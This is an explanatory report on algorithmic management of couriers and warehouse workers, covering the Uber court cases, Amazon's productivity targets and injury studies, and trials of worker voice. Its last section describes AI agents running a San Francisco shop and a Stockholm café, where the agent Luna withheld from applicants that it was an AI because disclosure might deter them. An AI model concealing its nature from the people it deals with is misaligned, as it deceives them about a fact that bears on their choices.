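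It makes sense to ask whether the reviewer talked to the driver. A reviewer who sees only the data that triggered the alert will often agree with the software, even after looking carefully. The driver may know something that isn't in the data, for instance that a strange route was a detour around an accident. The reviewer's agreement is weak evidence of a real check if the reviewer and the software used the same data.

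The ruling also affects what counts as escalation. If an AI manager passes an objection to someone who has formal authority but confirms every decision, the workers are in much the same position as if the AI had not escalated it. The EU's later Platform Work Directive also has rules on human review.

Uber also argued that its trade secrets justified withholding information about the decisions. This concern is real, since a detailed description of how a company detects fraud could help people commit it. The court accepted that Uber had secrets to protect, but not that this justified withholding everything. It ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data behind the deactivations, in a form that let them check whether the data were accurate and had been processed lawfully.

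The appeal court issued two other judgments the same day, in cases drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. It treated ride assignment, price calculation, driver ratings and fraud scores as automated decisions too. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a legal commentary on all three judgments, notes that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about how the algorithms worked. Drivers can rarely tell from their own fares whether a pay formula is unfair, but those who obtain their records can pool them and compare pay for similar trips.

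In October 2023, six months after the appeal ruling, the district court found that Uber had failed to comply with the order to provide information to two of the drivers who had won, one from Britain and one from Portugal. They still could not check the reasons for their dismissal. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Netherlands*, 2023). The drivers' union, ADCU, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business interests.

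### Toronto and Boston in 2026

Workers in Bologna and Amsterdam took their objections to court. Hundreds of food couriers in Toronto gathered outside City Hall on 2 November 2026 and marched to Uber's office. They wanted a living wage, health insurance, an explanation of how the company calculates their earnings, and an end to arbitrary deactivations.

Socialist.ca's *From Amsterdam to Toronto, Uber workers fight back* (2026) attributes the march to nearly eight months of organising by Delivery Drivers United, a group of more than 900 couriers from several platforms. The article openly supports the couriers and includes no reply from Uber. It mentions no concession, but it appeared only four days after the march, which is too soon to call the protest a failure.

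The four demands would need different responses. Uber could explain how it calculates pay without changing anyone's pay, and couriers could then check the explanation against their records. Whether deactivations are arbitrary is also partly a question of fact, because Uber's files should show what evidence it had in each case and whether anyone heard the courier's side. The other two demands, like most complaints about pay, are mainly about how to divide money.

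The same article describes *In This Together*, a documentary by the Dutch filmmaker Lisette Olsthoorn that recreates a meeting between three Uber drivers and three Uber employees that took place during protests outside the company's Amsterdam offices. Drivers who normally deal with an app had to gather on the street to talk to staff, and there is no indication that the employees they met had the authority to change fares.

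Two weeks after the Toronto march, Uber and Lyft drivers rallied in a Boston car park to demand their first union contract. Forry (2026), in *Uber and Lyft drivers rallied at Bayside lot for first union contract*, notes that Thanksgiving, one of the busiest travel periods of the year, was approaching. A threat to stop work puts more pressure on a company at busy times, so a score like Deliveroo's, which includes an extra measure for peak hours, can penalize strikers heavily.

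A contract would give the Boston drivers agreed terms that the companies could not change on their own while it lasted, and a union to enforce them. A march or a court order about past decisions provides neither. Few platform protests lead to a contract. Umney and colleagues classed fewer than 5 per cent of the events they counted as a formal step of any kind, such as founding a union, setting up a works council or signing a collective agreement.

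## What happened when warehouse workers protested against automated targets?

Most warehouse jobs involve scanning something every few seconds, so software can time a picker far more closely than a courier. Amazon, the best-documented case, employs more than 740,000 people in over 1,000 American warehouses. Its pace of work has led to protests, a Senate investigation and a fine in France.

### From a scan to a warning

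The US Senate's committee on health, education, labour and pensions (HELP) spent eighteen months investigating Amazon. Its majority staff, under Senator Bernie Sanders, published the results in *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024). They interviewed 135 workers and used internal documents, although Amazon supplied only 285 of these.

Amazon derives three measures from workers' scans and log-ins. "Rate" is the number of items a person handles in an hour. "Takt time" is the average number of seconds between scans. "Unknown idle time" is time spent logged out or inactive without a reason Amazon considers valid. Pickers told the committee about expected rates of up to 450 items an hour, and people who feed small packages into a sealing machine described a rate of 600, or one every six seconds. One worker had to average no more than 13 seconds between scans, including time lost to toilet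 trips, stretching and machine faults.

Amazon denies having fixed quotas. It says it bases its expectations on what a site's team accomplishes in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season. The committee found whiteboards showing hourly rates and concluded that Amazon was playing with words. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a target can change every week and still be mandatory for whoever is working that day. But a target based on the current team's output doesn't account for workers who got hurt at that pace and quit.

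Each week Amazon compares workers who do the same job at the same site, and the slowest 5 per cent may receive an automatic written warning. Repeated warnings lead to dismissal, though Amazon says this rarely happens. In a group of 60 pickers, three are always in the slowest 5 per cent, however fast everyone works. As with Deliveroo's booking scores, the first people to slow down in protest take the biggest risk. But if all 60 slowed down equally, a target based on the team's output would eventually fall. In 2020 Amazon also gave warnings only to workers at or below half the expected rate, which would protect most people who slow down a little. The committee could not establish whether that condition still applied.

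In at least several warehouses, human supervisors have to find the slowest workers during each shift, check that they know their targets and coach them. Managers also decide how much idle time to excuse. In December 2023, a worker in Washington state said that 48 minutes of idle time were due to several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back, and issued a written warning for the other 34. Managers can ask about idle time more than a week later, so some workers keep a notebook or a timer in case they have to account for their time.

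A supervisor can excuse minutes but usually can't change the target. One told the committee that her own bosses judged her on these checks, and that she felt uneasy about pushing someone who might just be having a bad day. So telling a supervisor about the pace isn't enough to escalate an objection to it.

### Project Soteria

In 2020 an internal Amazon team called Project Soteria examined 42 variables to find out what was causing injuries. The pandemic had created something like an experiment, because in March Amazon stopped issuing automatic warnings for slow work, and for about two months it allowed unlimited unpaid time off. The team found that injury risk rose with the pace of work and that the pause in warnings had helped reduce injuries. In some warehouses a worker's risk doubled after a first speed warning, which the team thought might be due to stress and fear of dismissal. For an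 average full-time employee, every 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15 per cent.

The team asked to keep the pause while it kept studying the effects, and to test more generous time off at some sites. Senior leaders refused both requests. They wanted proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity and the ability to deliver on time". The team then suggested warning only the slowest 3 per cent. Amazon did this when it resumed warnings in October 2020, but later went back to 5 per cent.

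Amazon also tried rotating pickers into other jobs at a warehouse in Washington state between April and June 2021. Strain injuries fell by half among pickers who spent at least a quarter of their shift on other work. Their average rate first dropped from 300 to 260 items an hour, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. The committee found no evidence that Amazon made this programme permanent, although the company has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation.

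In 2022 Soteria proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new robotic shelf arrived at a workstation. Amazon asked Core AI, an internal team of economists, engineers and scientists, to check the analysis. Core AI found that faster workers had fewer injuries and suggested that "frailty" made some people both slower and easier to injure. It recommended against the proposed trial of this gap, and Amazon dropped the trial.

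Neither team's evidence settles whether the pace was causing injuries. Core AI could not follow individuals over time and acknowledged that some people may have been slow because they were already hurt. It also had no data on the targets people were trying to meet. Soteria's finding about warnings has a similar weakness, since a worker with a sore back may slow down, get a warning and only then report the injury. Austin Nichols, a Core AI economist, later testified that Soteria had not controlled for other factors and disputed that the pause had reduced injuries. A trial that introduced the gap at randomly chosen sites would have provided much better evidence than either analysis.

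### Project Elderwand

In about 2021, another team, Project Elderwand, calculated how many items a picker could handle before the risk to the lower back became too high. The limit was 1,940 in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks, but pickers were averaging 2,398 a shift. Under the team's proposal, the system that enforced a minimum pace would also have enforced a maximum, by having the workstation software stop assigning items to anyone who was going too fast and tell them to rest.

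Amazon approved a preliminary trial that the team had designed to find operational problems. It was too small to measure any effect on injuries. The company's lawyers told the committee that the tool had not worked, citing testimony that it could not enforce the limit. That is a reason to build a better tool, but it does not show that the limit was wrong. Amazon could also have lowered the target, but the committee found no sign that it did.

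However, the benefit might have been smaller than the team expected. The team estimated that the limit would cut the risk of strain injuries by 19.1 per cent. The average picker's workload would have fallen by the same percentage, so the team probably assumed that risk falls in proportion to the number of items handled. But it also estimated that every extra 100 items raises injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9 per cent, which means that handling 458 fewer items would reduce the risk by only 3 or 4 per cent.

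### Amazon's reply and the latest injury figures

Amazon says the committee's report is "wrong on the facts" and relies on selective, outdated information. It mainly argues that deliveries became faster between 2019 and 2023 while injuries fell, and it attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers and reducing the steps in between. This is a good answer to the claim that fast delivery must injure people, but it does not show whether a picker who handles 350 items an hour is more likely to get hurt than one who handles 216, because a parcel can arrive sooner without anyone picking faster.

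Amazon also says that its economists found Soteria flawed and that the company never used it. The temporary change from 5 to 3 per cent is hard to reconcile with the second claim, since it matched what the team had recommended two months earlier. Amazon describes Elderwand as a routine check of forced breaks, which turned out to be ineffective.

Amazon has had more success in legal proceedings. After six weeks of testimony, a judge in Washington state threw out the state regulator's citations, ruling that the regulator had not proved the pace was hazardous. Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal. Amazon also announced that the federal regulator, OSHA, later agreed in a settlement to withdraw all but one of its ergonomic citations. These outcomes count against the committee's conclusions, but a failure to prove that the pace was hazardous is weaker evidence than proof that it was safe,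 and a settlement is weaker evidence still.

Amazon points out that the committee's 135 interviewees were about 0.018 per cent of its frontline workforce and that many were anonymous. People who volunteer to speak to a Senate investigation are a poor guide to how common a problem is, but the internal studies do not depend on them. Amazon also says that the vast majority of its workers meet expectations and that the on-screen games, which the committee says push people to speed up, are optional. It denies that its first-aid centres delay treatment and keep injuries out of the records, and says that OSHA found only small clerical errors.

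Some of the improvements Amazon lists do not require slower work. Its software now directs people to pick and stow goods between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which Amazon says reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5 per cent and on the shoulder by 7 per cent. Workers can report hazards through an app called Dragonfly, and Amazon says it acted on more than 200,000 pieces of feedback from the app in 2023.

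The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the injury records. The table shows the committee's figures for recordable injuries (those that need more than first aid) per 100 full-time workers.

| Year | Amazon warehouses | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

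Amazon prefers to compare itself with large warehouses because its own average 1,400 employees. But it runs about two-thirds of the country's warehouses of that size, so the comparison group is mostly Amazon's own warehouses. The committee compared Amazon with all other companies' warehouses and found that Amazon's injury rate was nearly double theirs in every year from 2017 to 2023, but that comparison includes many small sites. The best benchmark would be other companies' large warehouses, which neither Amazon nor the committee provides.

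The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, has published a series of reports critical of Amazon. The latest, *Failure to Deliver* (2025), calculates that Amazon's injury rate in 2024 was still more than 80 per cent above the company's own goal for 2025, and that serious injuries were nearly twice as frequent as at other warehouses. According to figures Amazon has since published, the rate of recordable injuries in its American warehouses fell by 16 per cent in 2025, to 39 per cent below the 2019 rate. The rate of injuries that made a worker miss at least a day of work did not change that year, but was 79 per cent lower than in 2019.

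Amazon's percentages, applied to the 2019 rate in the table, imply about 6.5 injuries per 100 workers in 2024 and 5.5 in 2025. The rate fell sharply in 2020, was at about the same level in 2024, and fell again in 2025. Amazon paused its speed warnings in 2020, but so much else changed during the pandemic that the timing is weak evidence that the pause caused the drop. Some of the 2025 drop may reflect a wider trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025* reports that injuries across American private industry also fell that year, for the third year in a row.

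### East African workers in Minnesota

In 2018, Ramadan overlapped with the weeks before Prime Day, Amazon's big summer sale. Activists told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that more than 1,000 East African Muslims worked at four Amazon warehouses around Minneapolis and St Paul. Many were fasting and wanted time off just as the company needed to fill its shelves.

That June, workers and supporters walked into the warehouse in Eagan and gave a manager a signed list of demands, including air conditioning and two-person loading crews. The Awood Center, a local organisation for East African workers, helped arrange it, according to the Union Advocate's *Amazon workers sound alarm on conditions inside Eagan warehouse* (2018). These two demands would have made the work less exhausting without necessarily changing the hourly target.

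Amazon provided prayer mats, turned a conference room into a prayer space for Ramadan and approved shift transfers for fasting workers, according to About Islam's *Amazon Muslim Workers Demand Better Conditions*. A New York Times article reprinted by Portside reports that Amazon also met with workers, and for one meeting flew in a Muslim manager from Texas who worked on religious accommodation. Managers later committed to meeting workers every quarter and answering complaints within five days, In These Times reports.

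Workers credited the meetings to more than a year of organising by Awood. Amazon told the Star Tribune that the meetings were community engagement, like its work with veterans, and not a negotiation (*Somali workers in Twin Cities force Amazon to negotiate over productivity demands*). The workers' explanation is more convincing, because the talks followed the protests and Amazon had previously avoided direct talks of this kind. Conditions also favoured the protesters, since workers were hard to find and the first protest came shortly before one of Amazon's busiest periods.

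Workers voted for a walkout in December 2018, during the Christmas rush, and continued to complain that productivity pressure left too little time for prayers or the toilet. Amazon said in CBS News' *Muslim Amazon employees say they fear taking time to pray at work* that prayer breaks of less than 20 minutes were paid, and that it would adjust productivity expectations for longer, unpaid ones. It did not mention an adjustment for the shorter breaks. Without one, a picker who has to handle 2,700 items in nine hours and takes two permitted 15-minute prayer breaks must average 318 items an hour for the rest of the shift, instead of 300, to avoid falling behind.

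Amazon granted the requests that required only a room, a shift change or a meeting, but there is no evidence that it lowered the general target. Sahan Journal reports that in a later summer about 200 workers rallied outside the Shakopee warehouse for higher pay and threatened another walkout on Prime Day. Awood also took the dispute to politicians. It published a report with the National Employment Law Project on injuries, staff turnover and discipline, and the Minnesota House of Representatives reports that a state legislator announced she would introduce a bill in response. Several states now have laws regulating warehouse quotas.

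### Idle time and the New York investigation

Amazon also changed how it measures idle time, but the link with protest is much weaker. In November 2020 it told members of Congress that "time off task" began to accrue once at least five minutes had passed between scans, so a six-minute trip to the toilet would have counted. In 2024 it told the Senate committee that the term covered only workers with more than an hour of unexplained idle time in a shift.

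The committee gives no date or reason for the change. Workers had complained about the measure, but members of Congress were also questioning Amazon about it in 2020, so political pressure is at least as likely an explanation. The new definition offers limited protection because Amazon also disciplines people for unknown idle time of less than an hour, as it did when it warned the worker in Washington state over 34 minutes.

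In October 2026 a coalition of labour, advocacy and community groups asked New York's labour department to investigate safety violations at Amazon, according to the International Brotherhood of Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026). Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* credits union members at one New York warehouse with winning a state investigation after injuries there. That result closely matches what the protesters sought, though an investigation may still find no violation. Going to a regulator also brings the objection to someone Amazon doesn't employ, which helps when local managers can't change the target.

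### The French case against the indicators

Employee complaints and press reports prompted the French data protection authority, the CNIL, to investigate Amazon's warehouses in France, according to Willkie's *CNIL fines Amazon € 32 million for illegally monitoring employees* (2024). The CNIL fined the company €32 million in December 2023. It objected to indicators that tracked how long a scanner had been inactive and how fast a worker scanned items, and it considered keeping all the resulting data and statistics excessive, according to the Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over 'intrusive staff surveillance'* (2024). The case also involved rules on telling people how their data is used and on keeping it secure, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *AMAZON FRANCE LOGISTIQUE*.

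On 23 December 2025, more than six years after the CNIL's inspections, France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land reports that the judges overturned key findings and held that some tools for tracking productivity in real time were lawful. The ruling makes it harder to argue that timing workers' scans is unlawful in itself, but Amazon still had to pay a large fine, so the court did not approve the whole system.

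How useful an indicator is depends largely on when someone looks at it. If a supervisor sees immediately that a scanner has recorded nothing for ten minutes, they can go over and find a jammed conveyor or a worker who feels ill. Two weeks later, the supervisor has only the recorded gap, and the worker has to remember what happened. The scanner measures only the time between two scans, so deciding whether the worker was to blame requires other evidence.

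### When workers preferred the algorithm

Workers do not always object to direction by software. In the Alibaba trial mentioned earlier, pickers thought it fairer to get their lists from a machine. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) described the experiment in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*. McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* puts the efficiency gain at between 15.56 and 17.86 per cent, slightly less than Olin Business School had reported from an earlier talk.

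The effect lasted beyond the first day, so novelty alone does not explain it. The researchers found it again in a second field experiment with different warehouse workers. In online experiments, people in the United States also rated algorithmic assignment as fairer. The same algorithm produced both groups' lists, so the researchers, quoted in the UCLA Anderson Review, describe this as an effect of framing.

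Some earlier research may explain this reaction. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reviews studies that found higher productivity under AI management when people valued its consistency and impartiality, especially if they expected human managers to be biased. A worker who suspects a supervisor of favouritism can welcome software that shares out tasks and still think its target is too high. The Alibaba experiment did not test how workers react to a faster pace or automatic warnings.

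Software can also assign work badly. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases compiled by either a manager or an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists. Unlike in the Alibaba trial, the assignments could differ, and managers used their discretion to match cases to analysts. Suggesting a completion date raised the share finished on time by about 4 points. An automated target can therefore help even where automated assignment does harm, at least in an office, where the target doesn't put anyone at risk of a back injury.

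### Why warehouse harm is harder to see than low pay

Workers in one building can organise more easily than couriers spread across a city. They share a target, an employer and a car park, and in Eagan they could hand their demands to a manager on the spot. Many of the Minnesota workers also shared a language and a religion, and had a local organisation that could speak for them.

Warehouse workers have more trouble than couriers showing that a target is harming them. A courier can see a pay cut in one week's earnings, but a picker's strain injury builds up over thousands of repetitions. For months, the only sign of it in the picker's data may be a slightly lower rate, which the software treats as poor performance. Amazon says strains and sprains of this kind make up more than half of its recordable injuries.

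Even one warehouse's injury log may contain too few cases to show whether a higher target causes more injuries. At Amazon's 2023 rate, 60 full-time pickers would average about four recordable injuries a year. If a higher target raised the risk by 20 per cent, the average would still be below five. Even at the old target, five or more injuries would happen by chance in about one year in three, so the log could take decades to reveal the difference. Across Amazon's American warehouses, the same increase would mean nearly 10,000 more injuries a year, and the company could detect it within weeks. The pickers can't see data on that scale, but they can tell each other about sore shoulders long before anyone records an injury.

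## What do trials show about letting workers change how they are managed?

Workers who object to an instruction can get a hearing, an explanation or a change. In the fictional warehouse, the 36 signers get a hearing if someone with authority listens to them, an explanation if the deployer tells them why the target is 120, and a change if the target comes down. Research on "worker voice", employees' say in how their workplace runs, often tests several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which one produced the result. The difference matters for an AI manager because a language-model agent can easily acknowledge a complaint and give reasons, but lowering a target may reduce output and require a permission that the agent doesn't have.

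### A hearing with no change

The best test of hearing workers out without changing anything else was at Shahi Exports, India's largest clothing exporter. In *Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice*, Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham (2022) studied 1,871 of its workers in 2016, just after the annual pay rise. The workers had expected a rise of about $23 a month on average, but all of them got about $6.

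The company then picked about half of them at random for a confidential survey about their job, pay and supervisor. Outside interviewers told them that Shahi wanted to know how satisfied its workers were. Over the following months, the workers picked for the survey were 20 per cent less likely to quit than the others. Managers did not see even a summary of the answers until the study period ended, so the difference cannot be due to managers acting on them.

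The average effect is less certain than that figure suggests. By the end of November, 18 per cent of the whole sample had quit, and the two groups' quit rates differed by about 2 percentage points. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in four. The effect is statistically significant only when the researchers adjust for differences between workers, especially how long each had been at the company.

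The evidence is stronger that the survey helped disappointed workers in particular. Most of the effect came from the quarter of workers whose expectations had been furthest above the actual rise, and the survey did not make workers who got what they expected less likely to quit. However, the researchers did not register an analysis plan in advance, so we can't rule out that they chose this comparison after seeing the data. Their further checks also pointed to disappointment as the main reason the effect varied.

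The survey cost about $3,500 in total, and Adhvaryu and colleagues estimate that it saved the company about twice that in recruitment and training.

A second Indian trial, reported in *Sotto Voce* (Adhvaryu, Gade and colleagues, 2021), gave workers a permanent way to contact their employer anonymously by mobile phone. Only 5 per cent said they had ever used it, yet quits were 10 per cent lower and absenteeism 5 per cent lower than in the control group. If the users had been as likely to quit as everyone else, keeping every one of them would have cut quits by only 5 per cent. So either the users were unusually close to leaving, or the channel also affected people who never used it, perhaps through improvements that other workers' messages prompted. The researchers' own explanation is that people value being able to complain even if they never do.

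### Meetings in a Chinese clothing factory

Experiments on participation at work go back to the 1940s, when the psychologist Kurt Lewin and his colleagues studied factory workers who had more say in how they worked. Coch and French published the best-known early experiment in 1948. In *Having a voice in your group*, Wu and Paluck (2025) used a version of Lewin's method with 1,752 sewing workers in 65 groups at a Chinese clothing factory.

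Supervisors there normally opened the day with a talk on technique and a production goal for each worker. In 31 randomly chosen groups, a research assistant replaced one of these talks each week for six weeks with a 20-minute discussion, during which the supervisor kept quiet. In the other 34 groups, assistants only watched and took notes, so that an observer's presence could not explain any difference.

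The factory paid by the piece, so earnings measured output. During the six weeks, workers in the discussion groups earned 10.6 per cent more than the others, without working longer hours. The gap stayed about the same for the next six weeks and remained statistically significant for nine weeks after the last meeting. In the 12 weeks after the meetings ended, 15 per cent of the workers in the discussion groups quit, compared with 23 per cent in the other groups.

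The meetings combined a hearing, an explanation and a small change in who set the goals. Besides listening to the workers, the assistants gave them the figures behind a goal (an order for 10,000 pieces in 20 days, for example, means 500 a day) and asked them to propose daily goals of their own.

Wu and Paluck looked for signs of which part of the group discussions had mattered. Workers in the discussion groups did not report knowing more sewing techniques than other workers, and the size of the goals they set did not clearly predict their output. Groups that talked more produced more, as did groups whose supervisors encouraged them to speak. Groups whose supervisors interrupted them produced less. This suggests that speaking up was itself motivating. But the researchers did not randomly assign how much each group talked, so a good supervisor might have led a group both to talk more and to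 sew faster.

In another Chinese trial, workers at a car manufacturer rated their managers, and the ratings counted towards the managers' pay. VoxDev's *Improving management through worker feedback* reports lower turnover, happier workers and higher productivity, mainly because the managers behaved differently. Workers said managers were nicer to them and listened to their ideas about problems on the production line. The Indian survey gave managers no such reason to change, so the two trials support different claims about why it helps to ask workers what they think.

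### Representatives with little power

Many European countries give workers elected representatives on company boards or on the shop floor. This is called codetermination, and its measured effects are mostly small.

Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), in *Voice at Work*, studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation in company decisions. Most firms that introduced representation set up an advisory council. The researchers compared how larger and smaller firms changed after the law came in, which removes differences that existed beforehand. Labour productivity rose by about 7 per cent more in the larger firms. Neither voluntary departures nor sick leave changed significantly, and workers' own ratings of their jobs improved slightly at most.

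The number of people who left their jobs and became unemployed or stopped working fell by 14 per cent. The law took effect during a severe recession, and Harju and colleagues suggest that better information may explain the fall. A manager who can show representatives that the firm really is in trouble may be able to agree with them on an alternative to layoffs. This is some of the best evidence that explanations matter, but it is indirect because the researchers did not observe what managers told the representatives.

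In 2008 Finland extended shop-floor representation to smaller firms, with even more limited effects. Finnish shop-floor representatives are much weaker than German works councils, the elected bodies that can block some of an employer's decisions.

*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that codetermination has zero or slightly positive effects on workers and firms. Of 30 older studies of worker representation on German boards and company performance, 10 found a positive effect, 11 found none and 9 found a negative one. The review used an earlier version of the Finnish study, in which the productivity gain was not statistically significant.

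The most likely explanation for the small effects in Europe is that representatives have little authority. They usually hold a minority of board seats, so shareholders can outvote them. Only 30 per cent of Finnish board-level representatives thought they could improve working conditions, 15 per cent thought they could affect wages and fewer than 5 per cent strategy. Jäger and colleagues add that European workers already had considerable informal influence, and that unions often negotiate pay for a whole industry. Both would reduce the difference a new council could make. A courier who deals only with an app has neither informal influence nor industry-wide pay bargaining, so representation may do more for couriers than the European results suggest.

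Strikes stayed about the same or rose slightly after ten codetermination reforms in European countries between 1960 and 2019, according to the same review. These estimates are imprecise, but they give no reason to expect fewer collective objections from a workforce with representatives.

### Changing the software

Unlike the research discussed so far, an OECD experiment concerns software that manages people. Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, took a simulated algorithmic management system into three German manufacturing firms and altered it in ways meant to affect both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives consulted one another and agreed on a design. They judged that it kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs.

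The conclusion about productivity depends on the participants' judgement, and people who have just negotiated a design have reason to think well of it. The result alone therefore doesn't show that consultation improves productivity. Confirming the participants' judgement would take output and injury records from normal shifts.

Such judgements can be unreliable, as they were in the Chinese factory. When Wu and Paluck asked workers there whether their productivity had risen, the discussion groups gave the same answers as the others, although the discussion groups' pay records showed a gain of more than 10 per cent. Wu and Paluck also cite reviews of earlier studies in which participation and behaviour had a correlation of 0.39 when people reported both themselves, but only 0.12 when researchers used more than one kind of measurement. The participants in Germany could therefore have overestimated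 or underestimated the effect of their design.

The experiment shows that the parties can agree on a design, but it covered only three firms, too few to estimate how often they would. The system was also a simulation, so nobody stood to lose a bonus or a job over the outcome. Milanez calls for trials with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

### Works councils and AI

In *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) surveyed managers at 440 German companies in 2025 and interviewed works council members at 233 of them. Management involved the council in introducing new technology in 53 per cent of cases, but in planning it in only 35 per cent. The researchers note that companies make the key design decisions during planning. A council that first hears of a system at its launch can ask for training, but by then someone has already chosen what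 the system will measure.

The number of surveyed companies with an agreement about AI rose from 4 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. Part of that increase could come from surveying different companies, but the number also rose from 2 to 12 among the 160 companies that took part in both years.

Managers who saw productivity gains from AI said their companies used the gains to improve products and reduce errors (82 per cent), cut overtime (70 per cent), make work less intense (47 per cent) and reduce staff (40 per cent). It is unclear how much councils influenced these choices. heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, a news report on the study, says that where management involves the council from the start, employees complain significantly less often that work has become more intense. The survey can't establish this, because the researchers interviewed managers and council members, not employees in general.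 Even a real correlation could arise because managers with harmless plans are more willing to discuss them.

Most of this AI does not manage anyone. The companies surveyed used it most in IT, for tasks such as network security and programming. A quarter used or were testing it in human resources, often as a chatbot for staff questions or to screen job applications. Companies that did not regularly involve the council tended to disagree with it about how long to test a system, whether to bring in outside experts, how to handle data and how far to monitor performance.

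Other German research is fairly positive. In a study of industrial robots described in Böckler Impuls' *Mitbestimmter Fortschritt nützt allen* (2025), factories with works councils had fewer layoffs, more training and faster productivity growth during automation. Many council members in another survey reported a lighter workload after AI arrived, according to *Mehr Arbeit, weniger Jobs?* (2026). Neither result is about software that gives people orders. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) examines how councils gain influence by comparing their attempts to shape AI tools at three German technology companies. Three cases can show what helps a council succeed, but they are too few to estimate the effect on productivity or working conditions. The Oxford Internet Institute, which is also studying German councils, describes the effect of worker voice on AI adoption as "largely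 unstudied" in *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*.

### Can a hearing backfire?

The Indian survey helped the company even though it led to no changes, but this may not work twice. Adhvaryu and colleagues give three possible reasons. Workers may have liked being asked, they may have credited the survey with improvements that would have happened anyway, or they may have expected improvements to follow. The last two depend on workers believing that speaking up makes a difference, and the study, which covered one survey and about five months, may have been too short for that belief to fade. If the pickers' AI manager thanked them for every petition but never lowered a target, they would probably stop believing that petitions make a difference.

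Being heard can also make workers more critical. In *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority* (2020), Wu and Paluck report that a month after the meetings in the Chinese trial ended, workers from the discussion groups were less inclined than the others to obey authority without question. They also saw more conflict between managers and workers in Chinese society, averaging 3.55 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.29 in the other groups. A smaller trial with 172 administrative staff at an American university also found less deference to authority. Yet the Chinese workers from the discussion groups rated their own factory as more caring and respectful than the other groups did. An employer that holds such meetings may end up with workers who like it better and object more often, which is a problem only for an employer that doesn't want to hear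 objections.

Fewer resignations can be a bad result if the complaint is about safety. Suppose ten of the 60 pickers would have quit over the new pace, and a sympathetic survey reduces that number by 20 per cent. Two more people then keep working at 120 items an hour. If that pace is injuring people, the deployer has saved on recruitment by keeping those two exposed to it. A hearing about a factual claim helps the pickers only if someone then checks the claim and acts on it.

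None of these studies directly compared hearing workers out, explaining decisions to them and letting them make changes. A warehouse company could do so by randomly assigning crews to three groups. The first would be heard, the second would also be told how the company sets the target, and the third would get both and be able to alter the target within limits. The company would need to record injuries as well as output and resignations.

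### What does not carry over to an AI manager

In nearly all these trials, people listened to the workers. The interviewers in India told workers that the company was interested in their answers, and in China the supervisor stood in the room and kept quiet. Workers may doubt that anyone is listening when software replies to their petition in three seconds, because the reply takes no effort and does not show that anyone in charge knows about the problem. The anonymous phone channel shows that workers can complain through technology, but that channel connected them with their employer.

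The trials also took place outside a dispute. The Indian survey came closest, since it followed a disappointing pay rise at a time of year when labour unrest is common. But its participants answered separately and in confidence, so their answers were more like individual reports than a joint statement. The Chinese workers met as a group, but the research assistants steered the conversation back to production. Neither trial shows how people react when their joint demand is refused.

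The Chinese workers were also paid by the piece, so they earned more when they sewed more, while a picker on an hourly wage may get nothing for going faster. A 10 per cent rise in a warehouse's output could also mean more strain injuries, so the deployer would have to check for those before counting it as a success.

The employers in these trials had also agreed to take part. The German results depend on having a works council, and workers who take orders from an app may not be able to elect one. Regional labour courts in Cologne, Schleswig-Holstein and Hamburg have ruled out elections at sites where an app or AI gives the instructions and no human management is present, according to Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations*.

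## How do language-model managers treat the people they direct?

In 2026 the startup Andon Labs put language-model agents in charge of two businesses with human staff, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The agents granted every request for time off and forgave every late arrival they counted, until one of them recommended dismissing a worker. They managed only a handful of people, too few to show how often AI managers elsewhere would behave this way. Unlike a dispatch algorithm, however, these agents could read a complaint and act on it, and Andon recorded what they did over several months.

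### A shop and a café run by agents

The San Francisco agent, Luna, runs Andon Market, which sells books, candles, prints and games. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon rented the premises for three years, gave the agent a company card, internet access and a $100,000 budget, and told it to set up a shop there and run it profitably. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours. It monitors the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line, and customers talk to it on a corded telephone.

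A second agent, Mona, runs the Stockholm café. Fortune (2026) reports that Mona advertised for a barista, screened CVs, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers on its own. Luna hired in much the same way, and offered some people work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. Luna did not always disclose that it was an AI unless an applicant asked. It explained that disclosing this in a job advert "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

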